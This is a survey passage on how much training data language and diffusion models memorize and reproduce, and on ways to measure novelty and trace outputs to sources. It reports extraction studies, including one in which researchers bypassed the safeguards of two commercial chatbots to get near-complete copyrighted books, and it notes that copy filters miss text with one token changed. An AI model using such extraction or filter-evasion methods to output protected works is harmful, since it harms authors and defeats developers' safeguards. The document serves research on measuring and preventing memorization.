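A model that samples its tokens may copy a passage in some runs and not in others, so researchers now try to estimate how often released models will produce a copy. The estimates vary greatly between books and between models. Most come from deliberate attempts to extract training text, so they do not measure how much copied text ordinary users receive, which requires a different kind of study.

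### How many runs a test needs

Suppose an engineer prompts a model with the text that precedes a 50-token passage, and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9. The chance of getting the whole passage in one run is q = 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, which is roughly one run in 194. As in the earlier example of an engineer who reads ten outputs, the chance that at least one of n independent runs contains the copy is

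1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The chance of seeing at least one copy is about 40% in 100 runs and 99% in 1,000, so an engineer who runs the prompt 100 times will probably see none.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, calculated q directly instead of running every passage of a book a thousand times, which would be very slow. They ran the prompt and the passage through the model together once, read off the probability of each correct token, and multiplied these probabilities. This requires access to the probabilities, which anyone who downloads the weights has. They assumed a common form of sampling that considers only the 40 most likely tokens at each step, and counted a passage as extractable if q was at least 0.1%, which requires a geometric average probability of about 87% per token.

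The older 50-token test uses greedy decoding and gives only a yes or a no, so it can make a passage seem easier or harder to extract than it is. It would count the passage above as memorized, because the correct token is the most likely one at every step, but it would not show that a user who samples gets the passage only once in 194 runs. It can also miss a passage that users would get often. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. With sampling, Meta's open-weight model Llama 1 13B reproduces the passage exactly in about one run in seven, but greedy decoding produces a slightly different version, so the older test does not count the passage as memorized.

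### Books in open-weight models

The 2025 study covered 200 books and 14 open-weight models. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that the developers of Llama and Pythia used for training. Cooper and colleagues drew 100 at random and picked the rest by hand, including bestsellers, obscure titles and books by authors who were suing Meta.

The researchers gave each model 50 tokens of a book, calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50, and repeated this every ten characters through the book. *The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000 overlapping passages. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one passage whose probability reaches a chosen threshold. The table gives the coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta.

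| Model | Book | Coverage at q ≥ 1% | Coverage at q ≥ 10% | Coverage at q ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

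Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce almost all of *Harry Potter* and George Orwell's *1984*, piece by piece, but almost none of some other books in the same collection, Books3. This variation doesn't show up in an average. When researchers drew passages at random from all of Books3, the model had memorized only about 0.6% of them. AI companies have used such low averages to call memorization a rare bug, which is accurate for most books in the study but not for these two.

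Models of similar size also memorize different amounts of the same book. With the 0.1% threshold, coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was about 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B. Newer Llama models generally memorized more of particular books than older ones of about the same size. Popular books were often the most memorized, perhaps because many websites repeat parts of them. The seven largest models all memorized the same two regions of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which contain famous quotations.

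Coverage also depends on prompt length. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. But some passages of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* did not appear at any prompt length tested.

Even when coverage is high, a person would need about half of a book's text as prompts to obtain the other half. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to generate *Harry Potter* from its opening, "Mr. and Mrs. D". The model continued from its own output, and a program supplied the chapter headings. The result was nearly identical to the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They call this an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested.

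### Telling memorization from a good guess

A high probability is evidence of memorization only if text the model has never seen gets a lower one. Cooper and colleagues ran the same calculation on books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training ended. In one, Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life*, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations counted as extractable. Every other passage had a probability below 10⁻¹⁵, less than a trillionth of the 0.1% threshold.

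*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* uses this comparison to set the threshold for memorization. It pairs a book from the training data with a recent one by the same author. The threshold is the highest probability the model gives any passage in the recent book, and a passage in the older book counts as memorized if its probability is higher. The recent book can contain old text, which would make the threshold too high. Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which is paired with *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven", so the researchers removed those passages before setting the threshold.

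For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, but practically nothing of *Killer Instinct*. These figures depend on how well a single new book represents unmemorized prose. Even so, when the researchers raised the threshold for *The Da Vinci Code* by a factor of 100,000, 55.6% of the book still counted as memorized.

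Much of that text will never appear in an output. Generating a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of success. At a thousand attempts per second, that is nearly seven times the age of the universe. With 100,000 attempts per passage, only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* could be extracted. The larger figure is relevant to what the weights contain, and the 12.3% to what users will receive.

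The same comparison shows how weak short matches are as evidence. The researchers tested the open model OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia passages from its training data and on passages from entries written later. With greedy decoding and 10-token targets, it correctly completed 7.54% of the training passages, but also 1.84% of the later ones, which is the false-positive rate. About a quarter of the apparent extraction therefore matched what the model would achieve on text it had not seen. With 50-token targets, it completed 0.74% of the training passages and only one of the 5,000 passages selected as newer, which turned out not to be new.

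### Copies with small changes

All the coverage figures above count only exact matches, so they leave out passages that the model reproduces with small changes, such as a different comma or spelling, or the sea-snail entry's change from "Distribution" to "Description". In their March 2026 paper, Cooper and colleagues count a 50-token output as near-verbatim if at most five single-token insertions, deletions or substitutions turn it into the original. The probability of a near-verbatim copy is the total probability of all outputs that meet this condition.

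Nobody can add up the probabilities of all the near-copies of a passage one by one, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion versions that differ in at most two tokens. Sampling works in principle, but a reliable estimate for a passage with a probability of 0.1% takes about 100,000 runs.

The researchers instead used beam search, which develops several continuations at once. At each step, the program extends each continuation with the 40 most likely next tokens and keeps the 20 most probable results. After the last token, it adds up the probabilities of the continuations that are near-verbatim. The total can be too low, because the search may have discarded other near-verbatim continuations, but it can't be too high. The search takes about as much computation as 20 ordinary runs.

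Llama 1 13B generates the exact text of the *Gatsby* passage with a probability of 14.3%. Two slightly different versions have probabilities of 14.8% and 6.7%, which brings the total to 35.8%. All the near-verbatim versions that the search found, including these, total at least 71.6%. A test for exact copies would find a copy in one of seven runs, although a reader would recognize the passage in about five.

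The gap was largest for passages that the model almost never reproduces exactly. In Llama 2 70B, the researchers found 1,606 passages of *The Great Gatsby* that were extractable only in near-verbatim form. For 1,289 of them, the measured probability of the exact text was zero. This can happen when a single token of the original is not among the 40 candidates at its position, because sampling then cannot produce the exact passage. In some cases, the near-verbatim probability was still above 0.85. The differences were typically as small as a space after a dash. The researchers suggest that the model may have trained on several editions of the novel.

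On Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B's training data, the share that counted as extractable rose from 0.61% with the greedy exact test to 1.42% with exact probabilities and 2.57% with near-verbatim ones. The rates stayed close to zero on entries written after the model's training, so there is no sign that the looser definitions of copying let in more false positives.

### Books in commercial models

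Outsiders cannot run these calculations on most commercial chatbots, because the chatbots return text without the probabilities the model assigned to it. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of them in August and September 2025 by giving each the opening of a book and repeatedly asking it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the text when asked directly, but the researchers first had to bypass the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

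Long outputs drift from the original in places, so Ahmed and colleagues needed a measure that tolerates small gaps without counting chance matches. Their program finds the stretches of words that match the book exactly and in order, and joins neighbouring stretches that only a few differing words separate. It then discards every joined stretch with fewer than 100 matching words. Near-verbatim recall is what remains as a share of the book:

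recall = matching words in the remaining stretches / words in the book

For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, recall was 95.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% for Grok 3 and 4.0% for GPT-4.1. Each figure comes from a single run, with settings the researchers chose separately for each model, and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so the figures can't be used to rank the models by how much they have memorized. Even GPT-4.1's 4.0% amounts to about 3,200 words, including one near-verbatim stretch of 821 words.

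The *Harry Potter* results are also far from typical. Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven books that are still in copyright, and most experiments recovered 10% or less. They mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized heavily, so a random selection would probably have yielded less. All four models failed to continue the opening of Courtney Milan's romance novel *The Duchess War*. They also failed on a novel published in July 2025, after they were trained, which is the expected result if the method detects memorization.

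Some of the text that did not count as extraction still drew closely on the books. GPT-4.1's recall for *A Game of Thrones* was zero, but it wrote a scene in which Ser Waymar, a character from the opening of the novel, faces pale attackers in a cold forest. The characters and events came from the book, though the wording was new. A recall of zero therefore rules out long copied passages, but the output can still be a close variant of the story.

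### Copying in answers to ordinary requests

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) looked for copied text in models' answers to everyday requests, such as a travel blog post about Rwanda or a satire about bad coffee. They gave 3,696 prompts to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because the companies do not disclose their training data, the researchers compared the answers with 10 terabytes of web text collected up to March 2022.

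They measured the overlap rate, the share of an answer's characters in stretches of at least 50 characters found word for word in the web text, excluding anything taken from the prompt. Fifty characters is about eight to ten English words, much shorter than the 50-token standard for extraction, so the measure picks up stock phrases as well as copied sentences.

Average overlap ranged from about 7% for Google's Gemini models to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. Aerni and colleagues found similar rates in more than 70,000 real conversations with older models, so the result does not depend on their choice of prompts. Explanatory writing overlapped three to ten times as much as creative writing, and requests for encyclopedia entries averaged over 27%.

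Human writers repeated less than the models. For short stories and for answers to "explain like I'm five" questions on Reddit, the median human text had no overlap, while the models' medians reached 7.5%. Film reviews were an exception, with a human average above 7% because some reviewers had plagiarized whole passages, though the median was again zero.

To find out how much of the overlap comes from memorization, Aerni and colleagues asked each model to write news articles about events from before and after its training ended. Overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events. Stock phrasing may therefore explain about half of the overlap in news articles about those events, and memorization probably explains much of the rest.

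Long copies were rare. About 2.5% of the answers contained a matching stretch of 100 characters, and about 0.01% had one of 1,000 characters. At that rate, a service that wrote a million such answers would produce about 100 with a copy that long. The longest copy in the study came from a plain request for a tutorial on setting up Nginx, a web server program. Prompts that encouraged creativity lowered the average overlap but did not eliminate the longest copies.

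These rates are probably underestimates for the models tested, because the web text left out private sources and everything published after March 2022. The models are also two years old, and rates for current ones may be higher or lower. It is safer to assume that current models show the same pattern of many short overlaps and a few very long copies, with no sign that the long passages are copied.

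### What output filters catch and miss

An output filter compares a model's output with protected works and blocks matches. Ahmed and colleagues encountered one in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes returned an empty response and a link to a page about preventing the recitation of copyrighted material. Developers can also train a model to refuse. Refusals were less consistent, and GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and later fulfilled an identical one.

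Such a filter is best at catching long, exact copies of works that the company has on file. It cannot detect copies of works the company lacks, such as another firm's private code. If it checks only for exact 50-token matches, one changed token in the middle of a passage can be enough for a copy to go undetected. The near-verbatim results suggest that models often make such changes without being prompted to. A filter that tolerates a few edits would catch these copies, but not GPT-4.1's retelling of *A Game of Thrones*, which contains no long match.

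A lower minimum length would make the filter block too much. Blocking every match of 50 characters would have interfered with a large share of the ordinary answers that Aerni and colleagues collected, where many matches of that length are only common phrases. It would also block legitimate quotations. Whatever minimum the company chooses, users will still receive copies shorter than that.

Filters also make the evidence about memorization harder to interpret, because when a commercial system returns nothing, an outsider cannot tell whether the model failed to produce the passage or the filter removed it. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can leave the filter out, so the developer's only lasting protection is to keep the text out of the weights.

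### Detecting copied images

Research on copied images began with the same kind of extraction. In 2023, separate teams led by Somepalli and Carlini showed that diffusion models can reproduce individual training images, as Stable Diffusion did with the photograph of Ann Graham Lotz. Researchers at first detected such copies by comparing finished pictures with the training set. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Broken Memories* that complex patterns can interfere with this comparison, and that it can't begin until the picture is finished.

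Newer detectors look for signs of copying inside the model. At each step, a text-guided diffusion model estimates the noise in the picture twice, once with the user's prompt and once without it. The program then exaggerates the difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely:

estimate used = estimate without prompt + w × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

Here w is a number greater than 1, often about 7. When a prompt is tied to a memorized picture, the difference tends to be unusually large because the prompt steers the process strongly towards that picture.

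Huang and colleagues measure how much the unfinished picture changes at each step. They calculate the average change and its normal spread from about 50 ordinary pictures, and their detector flags any picture whose changes fall outside that range. In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the detector's AUC was above 0.999. AUC is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen copy higher than a randomly chosen ordinary picture, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the program also kept the changes within the normal range, the model made no copies in the tests. The whole procedure added about 0.01 seconds per picture.

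Asthana and Belagiannis (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models Through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability*, flag a prompt for memorization before the model has made any picture. Starting from pure noise, their detector measures how much the model's estimates with and without the prompt differ when the model treats the picture as very noisy. It also checks whether that difference points in the same direction as the estimate without the prompt when the model treats the picture as almost clean. They report better results than earlier detectors that work before denoising, at about five times the speed of the best one.

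These detectors come closer than anything in the text research to predicting a copy before it exists. However, their main tests use Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, old models with well-studied faults. The tests also need prompts that are known to produce copies. *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (Joo, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study of ways to prevent copying, uses lists from earlier research with 500 such prompts for version 1.4 and 219 for version 2. Good results on these lists do not show how many unknown copies a detector would miss.

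Joo and colleagues distinguish three forms of copying. A model can reproduce a whole picture, a template (the same layout with different details), or only part of a picture. A detector that works well for whole pictures may do worse on the other two.

Copies are much rarer in daily use than in these tests, so most warnings could be false, as with the classifier that forecast memorized text. A company may accept false warnings if they only lead to slightly altered pictures. An artist who wants to know whether a flagged picture is a copy would still have to find the original, because these detectors respond to the model's behavior and do not identify the training image.

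## Measuring novelty by comparing outputs with training data

Finding the original of a suspected copy requires comparing the output with the training data. For text, a program can now search trillions of tokens in seconds and list every passage that the output shares with them word for word. Interpreting the results is harder, because ordinary phrases match even when nobody copied them, and the search misses borrowed ideas that have been reworded.

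### Counting new sequences

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words or tokens. The n-gram novelty of a text is the share of its n-grams that do not occur in the training corpus. Researchers calculate it for several values of n, because almost all individual words occur in the corpus but almost no sequences of 50 do. For each word in the output, they also find the longest sequence ending at that word that occurs in the corpus, and report the average and maximum of these lengths.

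A model trained on only two sentences, "the cat sat on the mat" and "the dog slept on the sofa", might write "the cat slept on the mat".

| Sequence length | Sequences in the output | New sequences | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 6 | none | 0% |
| 2 words | 5 | "cat slept" | 20% |
| 3 words | 4 | "the cat slept", "cat slept on" | 50% |
| 4 words | 3 | all three | 100% |

The longest matches ending at each of the six words are 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 and 3 words long, so the average is 2 and the maximum is 3. The sentence is new, although four of its five word pairs appear in the corpus.

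The length of the longest match matters because an output can contain a long copied passage even when most of its sequences are new. If a 1,000-token answer contains one copied passage of 100 tokens and shares no other five-token sequence with the corpus, 900 of its 996 five-token sequences are new. Its novelty is therefore about 90%, even though its longest match is 100 tokens.

Reading the whole corpus for every phrase would take too long, so a program first lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other in the list. To find them, the program checks the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the phrase, and repeats the process on the remaining half. For 4.6 trillion tokens this takes about 42 steps, and doubling the corpus adds one more.

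### Models compared with human writers

In *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) tested three small language models trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia. Each model was given 1,000 prompts of 512 words, taken from articles outside its training set, and wrote a 1,000-word continuation of every prompt. The articles' real continuations served as the human baseline.

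The models produced a smaller share of new short phrases than the human writers did. Of the models' word pairs, 2% to 3% were new, compared with 6% of the human writers'. For three-word sequences, the figures were 17% to 22% for the models and 31% for the human writers. Almost all of the models' sequences longer than six words were new, a higher share than for the human writers.

In a few extreme cases, the models copied long passages. McCoy and colleagues also tested GPT-2 against its own training data and found several outputs of more than 1,000 words that occur there in full. They suspect that repetition in the training data causes such copying. For example, the Wikipedia training set has 159 formulaic articles about The Boat Race, a rowing competition, and one 100-word passage that all three small models produced occurs in the set 56 times.

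In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) made the same comparison on a larger scale. They used their search program, Rusty-DAWG, to index the Pile, the 334-billion-token corpus used to train the Pythia models. They had each model generate 500 texts of 1,000 tokens without a prompt. Their human baseline was Reddit posts and scientific papers written after text collection for the Pile had ended.

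This was the reverse of the 2021 pattern. In the largest model's output, 8% of two-token sequences were new, compared with 5% in human text. For ten-token sequences, the figures were 93% and 98%. Merrill and colleagues suggest that larger models and corpora may explain the reversal.

The choice of human text may also have contributed. With the Pile's held-out documents as the baseline, the model seemed more original than people at every length. A quarter of those documents shared a passage of 50 tokens with the training set, which made the human writing look copied. McCoy and colleagues took their human text from the same collections as the training data, so repeated articles may have made their human baseline look less original too.

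Larger models wrote less original text by both measures. The average longest match rose from 4.2 tokens for the smallest Pythia model to 6.2 for the largest, compared with 4.7 for human writers. McCoy and colleagues had found no clear effect of size. Temperature had a much stronger effect. The share of new ten-token sequences dropped from 93% to 71% at a temperature of 0.5, and to 69% at zero. With a beam search that kept eight continuations, the model always produced the same text, which contained a 408-token passage from the Pile.

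An engineer who lowers the temperature to get more predictable answers should therefore expect more repetition of training text. Not all of this repetition is a problem, since many of the long matches were software licences and standard code. One was a 64-token passage from the Apache licence notice that occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile. Any rule based on match length would count this passage as a copy, but programmers are supposed to repeat it.

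### How OLMoTrace searches a full corpus

OLMoTrace makes this kind of search available to ordinary users. It works with OLMo, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. For the largest of these models, the data comprises 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

1. The program finds every sequence in the answer that occurs word for word in the training data and keeps only the longest version of each. A sequence cannot continue past the end of a sentence.
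2. It multiplies the corpus frequencies of the tokens in each sequence and keeps the sequences with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. These tend to be long or to contain unusual words.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each sequence. If there are more than ten, it picks ten at random.
4. It merges overlapping sequences, and excerpts that come from the same document.
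5. It ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the prompt and the answer, and highlights the matching sequences for the user.

In a test on 98 conversations, the first three steps, which do most of the computing, took an average of 4.46 seconds for answers averaging 458 tokens.

One use of OLMoTrace is checking facts. When an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, OLMoTrace found the same words in training documents and linked to the original web page. It also matched "I'm going on an adventure", from a story in the style of Tolkien, to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits.

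The second match is only five words long, so it is weak evidence of copying. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the output. Because of the rule about sentences, a copied paragraph appears as several separate matches, and the user has to notice that they all lead to the same document.

### Novelty scores and the judgement of writers

People who call a text original often mean that it is inventive, not just that its word sequences are new. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether n-gram novelty measures inventiveness. They recruited 26 professional writers to read 50 excerpts from *New Yorker* fiction, 50 passages by two OLMo models, and a few by GPT-5 and Claude. The writers judged whether selected expressions made sense on their own, fitted the context and seemed original. Expressions that met all three conditions counted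 as creative.

The study collected 8,618 ratings and compared them with a novelty score based on how poorly the word sequences in the training corpus predict each expression. An increase of one standard deviation in this score roughly doubled the odds that a writer would judge an expression creative. But among the quarter of expressions with the highest scores, about 91% of the ratings were not "creative".

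That figure overstates the score's weakness, because the writers found only about 7% of all expressions original, so most ratings in any group would have been negative. A more serious problem is that about a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average novelty scores. "Even when you're here, you're not here" consists of very common sequences, but one writer praised it for showing the narrator's emotional distance. GPT-5 wrote of blessings said "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs." That phrase scored very high, but a writer judged that it did not fit its context.

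Saakyan and colleagues found that in the OLMo models' passages, more novel expressions were less likely to fit the context. They found no such relationship in the human fiction. Training a model to maximize n-gram novelty could therefore make its writing stranger rather than better. The ratings do not show whether the score detects copying, though, because the writers judged only how an expression read.

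Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, combine n-gram novelty, which they call originality, with quality in one score, the harmonic mean:

score = 2 × originality × quality / (originality + quality)

Originality and quality each range from 0 to 1, and their harmonic mean is low if either is low. Text with an originality of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 scores 0.18, while text with 0.5 on both scores 0.5. The researchers had GPT-4o rate the quality of stories, lines of poetry and solutions to practical problems. Its ratings correlated moderately with human ratings (0.53 to 0.62).

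Raising the temperature improved the combined score at first by making the text more original. Beyond a point that varied by task, the score dropped because quality fell too far. In the poetry task, instruction training improved both originality and quality. The share of new five-token sequences rose from 41% for the base 7-billion-parameter OLMo model to 71% for the instruction-trained version, and quality rose from 0.39 to 0.62.

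The combined score is useful for comparing models, but it is little help in judging whether a particular output is a copy. Excellent text with two-thirds of its sequences in the corpus and poor text that is almost entirely new could both score about 0.5.

### Borrowed ideas in new words

A paraphrase can score as highly novel even when only its wording differs from the source. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts in language technology to look for such borrowing in 50 AI-generated research documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 36 new proposals for the study, and the other 14 were examples that earlier researchers had published to showcase their systems.

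The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a one-to-one match with the method of one or two earlier papers). A score of 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi counted 4 and 5 as plagiarism and asked the researchers who wrote the source papers to check these cases. Those researchers confirmed plagiarism in 12 of the 50 documents (24%). Including cases where they could not be reached, the total was 18 (36%).

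One of the confirmed cases was a proposal for measuring how certain a language model is of its answers. Its method matched the one in a 2023 paper step by step, but it used new terms, such as "resonance graph" for what the paper called a "weighted adjacency matrix". The proposal came from a study in which experts, who were scoring novelty and feasibility rather than searching for sources, had rated AI-generated proposals as more novel than human ones.

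The 24% may be too high or too low. Gupta and Pruthi told their experts to assume plagiarism, which could have led them to see too much of it, and in four cases the source authors lowered the score by two points or more. But the experts also had limited time and may have missed sources. No human-written proposals went through the same search, so the study cannot show whether people borrow less. Nor does the result measure memorization, because the system that wrote the 36 proposals retrieved published papers while generating ideas. The borrowed methods may have come from those papers rather than from the model's weights.

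Software did much worse than the experts. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise known papers as new proposals. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, an academic search system, identified none of the 36 disguised proposals they received. On a larger set, GPT-4o and Claude recognized about 89% of the cases when given the source paper. The rates fell to 69% and 51% when they had to find it with a search engine, so most of the difficulty was in finding the source.

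More recent systems are better at this under favourable conditions. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition to trace 200 AI-generated papers to their sources. Language models wrote each paper by merging and paraphrasing two to four real ones, and teams had to find those sources among 100,000 papers. The best system searched for each sentence separately, by wording and by meaning, and placed an average of 85% of the true sources in its top ten results. A standard keyword search still placed 58% there, because technical terms often survive paraphrasing.

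These conditions rarely hold outside a competition. The teams knew the sources were in the collection, and the organizers had selected generated papers that kept recognizable traces of them. Each system also returned a ranked list whether or not the paper drew on any of the documents in it, so someone would still have to read the candidates. One of the 200 papers apparently had no connection to its sources. It discussed digital health tools, but the model had been given papers on video production and image recognition.

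Exact matching can miss copied code after even smaller changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace found the source of seven-token snippets well, but did much worse than a rival method on snippets longer than 15 tokens whose variables and functions had been renamed. Each new name splits a long match into short pieces that many programs share.

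Instead of matching words, a program can compare meanings. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, define an output's novelty as its distance from the closest training text:

novelty = 1 − (highest similarity to any training text)

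They applied this to the entire training corpora of the SmolLM models, which took about 20 terabytes of embeddings and indexes. Two texts on the same subject are somewhat similar even if neither writer has seen the other's, so the researchers divided each similarity score by the typical score of new human writing. The first SmolLM models' output was about as close to the corpus as human writing when they continued a human text, and closer when they wrote without a prompt.

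This method can detect a paraphrase, but it also gives nonsense a high novelty score because nonsense resembles nothing in the corpus. Davydov and colleagues therefore counted only correct answers when they tested the models on mathematics and factual questions. Such a filter is harder to design for poems.

### Music and the problem of sameness

Deciding what counts as a match is harder in music. A cover version repeats a song's melody without using any of the original recording, while two unrelated dance tracks may share a tempo and a drum pattern. Lerch, Arthur and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music*, point out that the "content" of a piece has no clear definition, which makes plagiarism harder to identify than in text or images.

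Batlle-Roca, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Assessing Data Replication in Music Generation with Music Similarity Metrics*, tested five automatic measures of similarity. They pasted between 1.5 and 15 seconds of one song into a 30-second clip of another from the same genre, and checked whether each measure detected the copy. Four could detect copies of about three seconds, and in many cases copies of 1.5 seconds. One of these four, which compares the labels that an audio classifier assigns, could not distinguish a short copy from a long one. The fifth gave unrelated songs higher similarity scores than songs that shared a copied section.

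The researchers built the four working measures into a tool called MiRA, which leaves users to choose how much similarity counts as suspicious. They tested it only on exact copies of recordings, without changing the pitch or adding echo, and did not test it on music from a generative model. The results therefore do not show how well MiRA would find a melody that a model had reproduced with different instruments.

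### Searching without the training corpus

All these methods, including MiRA, work best with the model's own training data, which is often proprietary. When it is, outsiders have to use a substitute, as Aerni and colleagues did with web text. For the same reason, Saakyan and colleagues could only roughly estimate the novelty of expressions generated by GPT-5 and Claude.

Comparing outputs with a substitute for the training data can change the conclusion. Padmakumar and colleagues found that training OLMo on instructions and human preferences made its text more original, while an earlier study found that similar training made models less original. Padmakumar and colleagues think the results may differ because the earlier study used a large collection of internet text, whereas they searched the model's actual training data.

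A web search is even less complete, as it was for the artist who used Google's image search. Search engines leave out some results for speed or profit, and their indexes change constantly. A search may also find a page that the model did not train on, such as one published after the model was finished.

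## Estimating which training examples caused an output

A search of the corpus can find text that matches an output, but the model might have produced the same output without training on that text. Training data attribution is an attempt to determine whether an output would have been as likely if the model had never trained on a particular example. This can also be done for outputs that match nothing in the corpus. For large models, researchers can only estimate the answer, and their estimates have so far been better at identifying relevant kinds of text than the particular texts responsible.

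### Why nobody retrains once per example

The direct method is to remove the example, train the model again from scratch, and compare the two models' losses on the output. The difference is the leave-one-out effect. (Feldman's measure of memorization makes the same comparison for the removed example's own label.)

The corpus of the largest OLMo model has 3.2 billion documents, so measuring the effect of leaving out each one would take 3.2 billion training runs, each using about as much compute as the original. The result of any single run would also be somewhat uncertain, because training involves chance, for instance in the starting weights and the order of the data. Two models trained on the same data can assign different probabilities to an output, and this difference may hide the effect of one document. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites research that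 found the leave-one-out effect highly sensitive to such randomness.

### How an influence function works

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect from the finished model. The idea comes from robust statistics, which studies how far a few data points can shift an estimate, and Koh and Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017. Instead of removing an example, the method calculates what would happen if training gave it slightly less weight, and extrapolates from there to no weight at all:

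influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is the training example, q is the output in question (the query), and L is the loss. The formula has three parts:

- ∇L(z), the training gradient, has one number for each weight, which measures how much the loss on the training example would rise if that weight increased slightly. During training, the example pushes the weights in the opposite direction.
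- H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. Its inverse converts the loss of one example's push into a movement of the weights. In sharply curved directions, the other examples hold the weights in place, and in flat directions the weights can move far.
- ∇L(q), the query gradient, determines whether that movement makes the output more or less likely.

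Dividing the result by the number of training examples gives an estimate of how much the query's loss would rise if z were removed. A positive score therefore means that z supported the output.

Suppose a model has a single parameter and can complete "once upon a" only with "midnight" or "time". It trains on 1,000 such passages, 50 of which continue with "midnight", so it learns to give "midnight" a probability p of 5%. If the parameter is the log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], and the loss uses natural logarithms, a "midnight" passage has a gradient of p − 1 = −0.95. The curvature is p(1 − p) = 0.0475. If the query is also "midnight", the influence of one "midnight" passage is

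(−0.95) × (1/0.0475) × (−0.95) = 19

Dividing this influence by 1,000 gives the predicted rise in loss from removing the passage, 0.019, which lowers the probability of "midnight" from 5% to 4.906%. Retraining on the other 999 passages would give 49/999, or 4.905%. A "time" passage has a gradient of 0.05 and an influence of −1, so removing one makes "midnight" very slightly more likely.

The estimate is much worse if the corpus has only 20 passages, one of which contains "midnight". The probability is again 5% and the influence again 19, but the formula now divides by 20 and predicts that removing that passage would lower the probability to 1.9%. The true answer is zero, because no "midnight" passage remains. The formula still ranks the right passage first, but it badly underestimates how much the output depends on it. This is a problem for tracing copied text, since text that a model learned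 from a single page is a similar case.

### What large networks change

The one-parameter model has a single best setting, and training reaches it. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that the formula is well defined only at such a minimum and that large networks rarely meet this condition. Developers usually stop training before the model reaches a minimum. The loss also curves downwards in some directions and is flat in others, so the Hessian has no inverse. Damping, the usual fix, adds a constant to the curvature so that the inverse exists, but the result no longer estimates the leave-one-out effect. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) interprets its scores as the trained model's response to extra weight on a sentence, rather than as a direct forecast of retraining.

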